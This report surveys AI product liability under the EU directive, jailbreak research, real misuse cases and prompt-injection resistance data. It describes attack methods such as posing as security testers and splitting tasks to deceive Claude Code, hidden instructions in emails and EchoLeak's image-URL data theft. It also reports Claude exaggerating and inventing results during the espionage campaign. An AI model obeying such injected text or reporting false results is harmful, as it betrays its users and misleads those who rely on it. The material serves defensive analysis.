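The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove negligence. The central question in *Walters*, whether the developer took reasonable care, is therefore mostly irrelevant under the directive.

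A manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. The 1985 directive that this one replaces had a similar defence. In a 1997 case about that defence, an adviser to the EU's highest court gave the example of a discovery that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer might not be expected to know of. Hallucination is at the other extreme, since developers themselves warn their users about it.

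The defence is for defects that nobody could discover, so it is a poor fit for failures that were known but unsolved. A developer might argue that it knew its model would give some false answers but could not discover which ones. The English High Court considered a similar argument in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), brought by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence no longer applied once the risk was known, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. A court in Amsterdam had taken the opposite view in 1999, in a case about HIV-infected blood, so the question is not completely settled.

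Losing this defence would not make developers liable for every hallucination. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses like Moffatt's or reputational damage like Walters'. A more likely claimant is somebody who follows a chatbot's false medical advice and becomes ill. The developer could still argue that the advice was information rather than software, because the directive's preamble does not treat information as a product.

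The claimant would also have to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Developers will probably argue that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. The preamble limits this argument, because it states that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

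## Jailbreaks and the harms done with them

Unlike a hallucination, a jailbreak requires a user who wants something the developer trained the model to refuse. That user can try again after each failure, so developers have to defend against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Any harm that results depends on the user's choices as well as the developer's.

### Why refusal training can be circumvented

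Training a model to refuse changes how it responds but does not reliably remove what it learned in pretraining, so a jailbreak only has to bring out an ability the model already has.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks can work. The first is that a model's goals can conflict. It is trained to continue text in a likely way, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attacker can word a request so that refusing would go against the first two goals, and the model may then comply.

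The second reason is that safety training covers far fewer languages, styles and formats than pretraining. A large model may therefore be able to process a harmful request in a form that it was never trained to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own safety tests. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The control experiments are better evidence for the explanation, because GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers when the researchers changed an attack so that the goals no longer conflicted.

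The explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says researchers do not understand well enough why particular attacks work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for the second reason from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

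If the explanation is right, larger models alone will not solve the problem. Broader safety training can reduce the gap in coverage, but a more capable model can also interpret more kinds of input, so the gap may grow again. The conflict between goals is harder to remove, because a model that refused every doubtful request would be much less useful.

### How hard jailbreaks are now

Finding a method that works on nearly every request, which researchers call a universal jailbreak, is much harder than getting one forbidden answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information.

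The difference matters most for complicated crimes. Suppose a plan requires 20 separate answers. If a technique works on 75% of requests, the chance that it works on all 20 at the first attempt is about 0.3%. If it works on 98%, the chance is about 67%. Attackers can retry, but each failure gives the developer another chance to notice the attackers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models, often in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, though some took much more effort than others. For one system, an expert needed only 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that extracted answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, doing the same took more than seven hours and a new technique.

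This is about a fortyfold improvement, but it comes from a single pair of systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies, who works at AISI, gave figures of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, according to a summary of his talk from December 2025. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The time and money developers put into their defences mattered more. These findings fit Wei and colleagues' prediction about larger models.

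Universal jailbreaks were still possible in 2026. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, as saying that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. According to Forkast, OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, searching for jailbreaks automatically.

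Some developers' models are much harder to jailbreak than others'. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

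These results are compatible with AISI's because FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, while AISI uses experts who revise their attacks. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For a government or a large criminal group, $14,000 is a small sum.

Even the best-defended models still fail on some requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models with automated attacks that pursued 7,826 harmful goals, and had three other models check every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. Developers seem to have closed much of the gap in their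 defenses against disguises they know about.

The newest public comparison is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar but harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. One of the index's five tests checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. The index is therefore useful for comparing protection against common attacks, but a high score doesn't show that a model can withstand an expert attacker. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks later.

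FAR.AI concludes that weak security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". This fairly describes the difference between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, since FAR.AI found that every weakness in its tests involved a type of attack that other developers already defended against. But it does not apply to the jailbreaks that AISI keeps finding in well-defended systems. By July 2026, a developer with poor safeguards could have greatly reduced the risk of jailbreaks by using existing defences, but nobody knew how to eliminate it.

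### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-documented case of harm is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

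Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers deceived it by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained pattern of activity, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

Better refusal training could have helped only to a limited extent, because real security testers make the same requests as spies. Unlike spies, testers have permission from the owner of the computers, but a model can't confirm that from the conversation. Anthropic could have required proof of identity and permission before allowing such work, though this would have inconvenienced honest testers somewhat.

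The group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude, because it had government backing and relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Claude supplied labour. Anthropic estimates that it did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. If staff time was the limit, the same people could have handled five to ten times as many operations as they could alone.

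That estimate probably overstates what Claude accomplished, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, so hallucination gave the victims some accidental protection. The estimate is also Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check the company's account because it did not name the victims.

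### Misuse in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of them that had identifiable victims. The last column contains judgements based on the attackers' skills and methods, since nobody can rerun the attacks without Claude.

| Attacker | Reported harm | Possible without the model? |
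|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whom Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard | Email records from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | Probably, but more slowly and with more staff |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Over a terabyte of data from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another | Some of it, since the group was already known for large thefts |
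| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency | Some of it, though probably against fewer targets |
| One French-speaking political activist | Access to at least 14 organisations, and about 140,000 records that included political opinions | Unlikely at this scale |

Anthropic writes that none of the cyberattacks depended on a technique wholly new to defenders. The attackers stole passwords, sent deceptive emails and exploited weak or outdated software, as criminals did before language models. But with the model, one person could do work that used to require a team. It therefore made the most difference to the activist, who had no organisation to rely on, and probably the least to the spies.

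These four accounts describe the break-ins in much more detail than how the attackers got past Claude's refusals. Some requests may have looked like ordinary programming, so Claude would have had no obvious reason to refuse them. The cases are good evidence of misuse, but it is unclear how much of it required a jailbreak. Banning users also has limits, because the activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

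Refusals are clearer in two propaganda operations described in the same report. One was a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which ran about a thousand fake social media accounts. Claude refused some of the platform operator's requests and identified one document as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign reached real communities.

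In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce propaganda that a local radio station broadcast daily. Naming real people as militants could have made them targets for the security forces. Claude refused to do so, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but the refusal kept Claude from producing the most dangerous version. The station had existed since 2017, and human writers could have done the same work with more time and money.

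### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the death of a user, whereas the people in the other cases used a model against others. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

In their complaint, the parents call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

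OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it said ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, according to Storyboard18. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI's claim that any harm came at least partly from "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use".

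No court has decided who is right. OpenAI announced that a California court has combined a number of similar cases into one proceeding. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December 2026. Whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible was still an open question that day, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

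If OpenAI's account is correct, the case meets the definition of a jailbreak, but it is an unusual one. Unlike safeguards against hacking, which protect other people from the user, safeguards about suicide protect the user. That a distressed teenager got around them is therefore a weaker excuse than it would be if a criminal had. It is also hard to call such use unforeseeable in general, since OpenAI warned at ChatGPT's launch that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

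The alleged 200 flags matter for the decision test because, if the allegation is true, OpenAI's software had detected the danger. OpenAI could then have ended the conversations or had a person review them without first solving jailbreaks. But a system that flags messages about suicide may also raise many false alarms, and cutting somebody off can do harm too. It is also much harder to establish that a different response would have saved him than that one was available.

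### What developers can do without a cure

Many developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the user's input, the model's output or both, and block what looks dangerous. An attacker then has to get past the classifier as well as the model's training.

The main drawback of classifiers is that they also block harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. If catching the last harmful request meant blocking 2% of the harmless ones, the classifier would block about 10,000 more harmless requests. Classifiers also use computing power on every request they check, whether or not it is an attack. If they used a tenth as much as the main model, each answer would cost about 10%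 more to produce.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it set its classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even so, Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

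The government had shut down a product over what Anthropic considered a minor jailbreak. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison is the right one, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only unlocks what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find.

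Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder noted that the classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often, though Anthropic did not publish a rate. The company wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the software sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. False alarms therefore do less harm, because an honest programmer still gets an answer. But an attacker can also use whatever help Opus 4.8 is able and willing to provide. The cyberattacks in Anthropic's 2026 report all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved Fable. That is encouraging, but Fable had been available for only about two of the nine months covered.

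A developer can also restrict who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to secure their software. Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, is also limited to approved partners. This keeps the model from most attackers, but also from most honest users. The benefit lasts only until somebody else releases a similar model. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in AISI's cyberattack tests and was available to the public while Mythos was still restricted. The delay can still help if defenders use it to fix their software.

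The last option is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so there is less for a jailbreak to unlock. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Such filtering is unlikely to remove all of a model's hacking ability, because much of hacking is programming, which developers want their models to be good at. It may work better for specialised knowledge, such as parts of biology. AISI has seen early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but considers it unclear how precise and effective filtering can be in practice.

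### Why published weights leave fewer options

In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run it on their own machines. This lets researchers study the model and frees users from depending on the developer, but it also removes most of the controls described above. People who run their own copy can switch off the classifiers, and they have no reason to send risky requests to a weaker model. The developer can't see their conversations, ban them or limit access to approved organisations.

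Attackers may not need a jailbreak if a model's weights are published. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without safety classifiers, since a motivated attacker would run them that way.

A company that runs its own model can respond to a new jailbreak by updating a classifier, as Anthropic did within three weeks, or by taking the model offline. Once the weights are public, the developer can improve the next version but can't fix or recall the copies people already have. Removing dangerous training data is the main safeguard that remains in every copy, though someone with suitable data could still teach the model the missing material.

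## How well models resist prompt injection

A developer can ban a user who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but someone who hides an instruction in an email or web page doesn't need an account. The user whose agent reads the text may never notice the instruction. Much therefore depends on whether the model ignores it. Models got much better at this during 2026, but nobody can guarantee that they will always ignore hidden instructions.

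### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

An agent that summarises an inbox receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but the marks are tokens too. The model learns to respect them in training, but it has no equivalent of a database's parameterised queries to enforce the boundary.

David C describes the usual defences as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text for attacks. These methods can reduce the risk, but he warns against relying on filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

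He suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. For example, a stranger can't open somebody's inbox, but can send a message to an email assistant that can. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, perhaps by making it check who it is acting for. A language model can't make this check reliably, because it has to judge from the text itself.

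The argument shows that there is no guarantee a model will resist prompt injection, but not that every model must fail. A model might in principle learn to ignore every malicious instruction. Testing could not confirm that it had, because there are far too many possible texts, and nobody knows how to prove it for a large model. David C writes in one place that the risk "can't be mitigated", but his argument supports only his weaker statement elsewhere, that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate it the way they did SQL injection.

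Better marking would not solve the whole problem, because users often want an agent to act on other people's text. A user might ask it to follow the installation steps in a downloaded file or deal with the requests in their email. The agent then has to obey some of the outside text and ignore the rest, depending on what the user would want. A strict boundary between instructions and data would stop the attacks but also prevent the agent from doing this work.

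### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Many published defences looked excellent because their inventors had tested them against fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 jailbreak and prompt injection defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

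The researchers used four types of attack, all of which involve repeatedly trying an attack, scoring the result and revising the attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that bring the model closer to doing what the attacker wants. Reinforcement learning attacks use rewards to train a second language model to write better attacks. Search-based attacks keep the best attempts so far and have a language model vary them. For the fourth type, the researchers held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

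Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with a standard set of fixed attacks, but the search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a required step before the agent could complete the user's task, so repeating the task did not help.

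Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat. These rates are therefore not a criminal's chance of success. The results do explain why a good score against a fixed list of attacks means little. A defence may block every attack on the list and still miss a new version of the same trick. Image recognition researchers had already learned this, since variants of simple, known attacks had regularly defeated their published defences. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the largest developers had good reason to know it by October 2025.

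The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), by the AI company Reflection, compares 11 open-weight models under one fixed attack, a message that poses as the user. On two sets of tasks, the attack never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but succeeded 43% and 45% of the time against Inkling 1T. For Reflection's own model, Beam, the rates were 3.1% and 3.6%. Giving the agent a short policy of treating outside content as data reduced these rates to 0.3% and 0%.

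Reflection also hired the AI security company Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that revises its attempts. Shade worked in different software, with up to 200 attempts per scenario, and found a successful attack in most of them. Reflection warns that a rate of 0.00% against the fixed attack means only that no attempt succeeded in those trials.

A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is bad at completing tasks. The attack succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra only 1.2% and 4.6% of the time on two sets of tasks, but even without an attack, the model completed just 61% of the ordinary tasks in one set and 22% in the other. Some attacks probably failed because the model did very little.

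### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan also runs public competitions, which give a better idea of what skilled people can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

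The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, participants had to trigger the harmful action and also hide the attack from the user. This is realistic because people tend to read an agent's final answer and not the long log of what it did.

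Participants had some advantages over real attackers. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

That is reasonable as a comparison with ordinary attackers, but the results are not a strict upper bound. The participants could not respond to the agent over several turns, and in most scenarios an attack that worked but left a trace in the final answer counted as a failure. Volunteers are also not the strongest attackers. OpenAI later repeated the test on GPT-5.1 with an automated attacker, which succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

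For every model, successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts. The participants were evidently not running out of attacks that worked, so they would probably have found many more in a longer competition. They could also reuse some strategies, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's attacker is a model called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained it with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red because criminals could use it too. OpenAI's earlier *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated attacks on its browser agent.

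GPT-Red learned by attacking a group of defending models. It received a reward when it made a defender fail, and a defender received one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. Without the task requirement, the defenders might have learned to resist attacks by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and reported that this did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities.

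GPT-Red also worked against a real AI agent, which managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order.

The training helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red also helped to train the model, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. One class of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered had success rates reaching 95% or more on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10%, which could still be far above 0.05%.

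Indirect injection is proving harder to stop than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two versions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's October 2026 report that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the tests are comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks against Sol fell by only about a quarter, from 3.77% to 2.87%. Indirect attacks are likely harder to stop because an agent can't simply ignore the emails and web pages it needs to do its work.

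### How Anthropic's models improved

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures, which show how much an attack's success depends on the agent's task. In February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts worked was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

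Later models did much better. The table gives results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and for its predecessor. Both models reasoned at length before acting. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and 10 in the browser test.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, successful attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
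| Coding, scenarios with a success | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, successful attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Computer use, scenarios with a success | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, successful attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, scenarios with a success | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the first two tests were probes, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

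The lack of successful attacks on Opus 5 in the browser test was due more to auto mode than to the model. With auto mode on, attackers succeeded in only one of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in none against Claude Mythos 5. Without it, they succeeded in 71 scenarios against Mythos 5 but only 9 against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Dziemian and colleagues, like AISI, found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance.

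More reasoning does not reliably make a model more resistant to prompt injection. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 was less vulnerable when it reasoned at length (7.03% of attempts, compared with 17.44%), but in the browser test it was more vulnerable (31.5%, compared with 17.8%).

Anthropic describes these as tests against adaptive attackers, who refine their attacks by interacting with a model. But the coding test used an attacker trained against earlier models to attack Opus 5, so part of the improvement could come from the attacker being out of date.

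Anthropic compares its models with other companies' models on a benchmark built from a later Gray Swan competition. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from 28 scenarios. Gray Swan and its partners selected these attacks because they worked on several models. Anthropic had dropped an older benchmark because its models almost always passed. On the new one, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within fifteen. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within fifteen attempts, an attacker had a 16.5% chance against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

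This is strong evidence of progress from one Claude model to the next, but the benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, so the criticism by Nasr and colleagues applies to it. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Anthropic found that GPT-5.6 Luna was the most vulnerable of the three GPT-5.6 versions, at 43.9% within fifteen attempts, and Sol was the least vulnerable. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the order was reversed.

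Fewer figures exist for the newest models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark. Their successors came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No comparable rate seems to be public yet for Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

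The best evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor based on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which attacks on Carbon have succeeded. If so, Carbon is unusually resistant to prompt injection but not immune. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that other tests miss.

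### What a small rate means over many attempts

If each attempt against Opus 5 independently had a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifteen would succeed would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Anthropic reported 2.0%. The difference between the calculated and reported rates is much larger for some other models. The last row of the table shows results on an older Gray Swan benchmark, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

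| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Chance if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Rounding explains only part of the gap for Opus 5. The published 0.2% could have been rounded up from as little as 0.15%, but even at that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 2.2% of the time.

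The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack on Opus 5 has a 6% chance of working in one scenario out of 30 and no chance in the rest. A single attempt in a random scenario then works 0.2% of the time. Fifteen attempts in the vulnerable scenario have about a 60% chance of at least one success. Averaged over all 30 scenarios, that is 2.0%, which matches the reported figure. More attempts would never raise the average above 3.3%, because only one scenario in 30 is vulnerable.

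Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than the simple formula predicts, but they still help. In the coding test, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers can also learn from their failures instead of working through a fixed list of attacks, so their chances may rise with further attempts.

Even a 0.2% attack success rate matters when a model is widely used. Suppose agents running on it handle 10 million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction as effective as those in the benchmark. The agents would face 1,000 attacks a day, and about two would succeed, or 730 a year. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, about 31 would succeed each day, or more than 11,000 a year. These numbers depend heavily on how common attacks are. If only one task in a million contained an attack,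 about seven would succeed each year at the lower rate.

The calculation also treats attacks as random draws from the benchmark, but an attacker can choose the best one. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good for an agent inside a single company but weaker for a product anybody can buy, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and publish only the text that works, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine. Anthropic also notes that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If the text works on a particular model most of the time, people using that model face a much higher risk from it than the 0.2% average.

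### Whether prompt injection is solved

The Decoder's headline about the browser test, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is bolder than the article itself, which notes that the zero result holds only with auto mode on. The article adds that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. Even if attackers could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would have about a 5% chance of finding no successes. The attackers also had only 10 attempts per scenario, far fewer than in the coding test.

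A test that uses a fixed set of scenarios can miss attacks designed later. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a researcher whose attacks succeeded in most of a small number of tries against an Anthropic product that had scored 0.00% in a commissioned test. The sample is too small to give a reliable success rate, but even one successful attack shows that the product isn't immune.

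Prompt injection is still unsolved for general-purpose agents, but developers have reduced it a great deal. David C's description of the problem from December 2025 does not mean that all models are equally exposed. On the Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with fifteen attempts was about 22 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Opus 5. A deployer can lower the risk considerably by choosing a resistant model and turning on its safeguards. David C advises that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

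## Data theft through instructions hidden in emails and web pages

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. Anyone who emails an employee can therefore add text to what it searches. In January 2025 Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use this to steal company data with a single email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

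### How EchoLeak worked

The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the victim asked Copilot about something the email mentioned, such as staff onboarding or leave. Copilot found the email, followed its instructions and put sensitive data into the address of an image in its answer. The victim's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the data in the address to the attacker's server. The victim would have seen at most a broken image, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak*.

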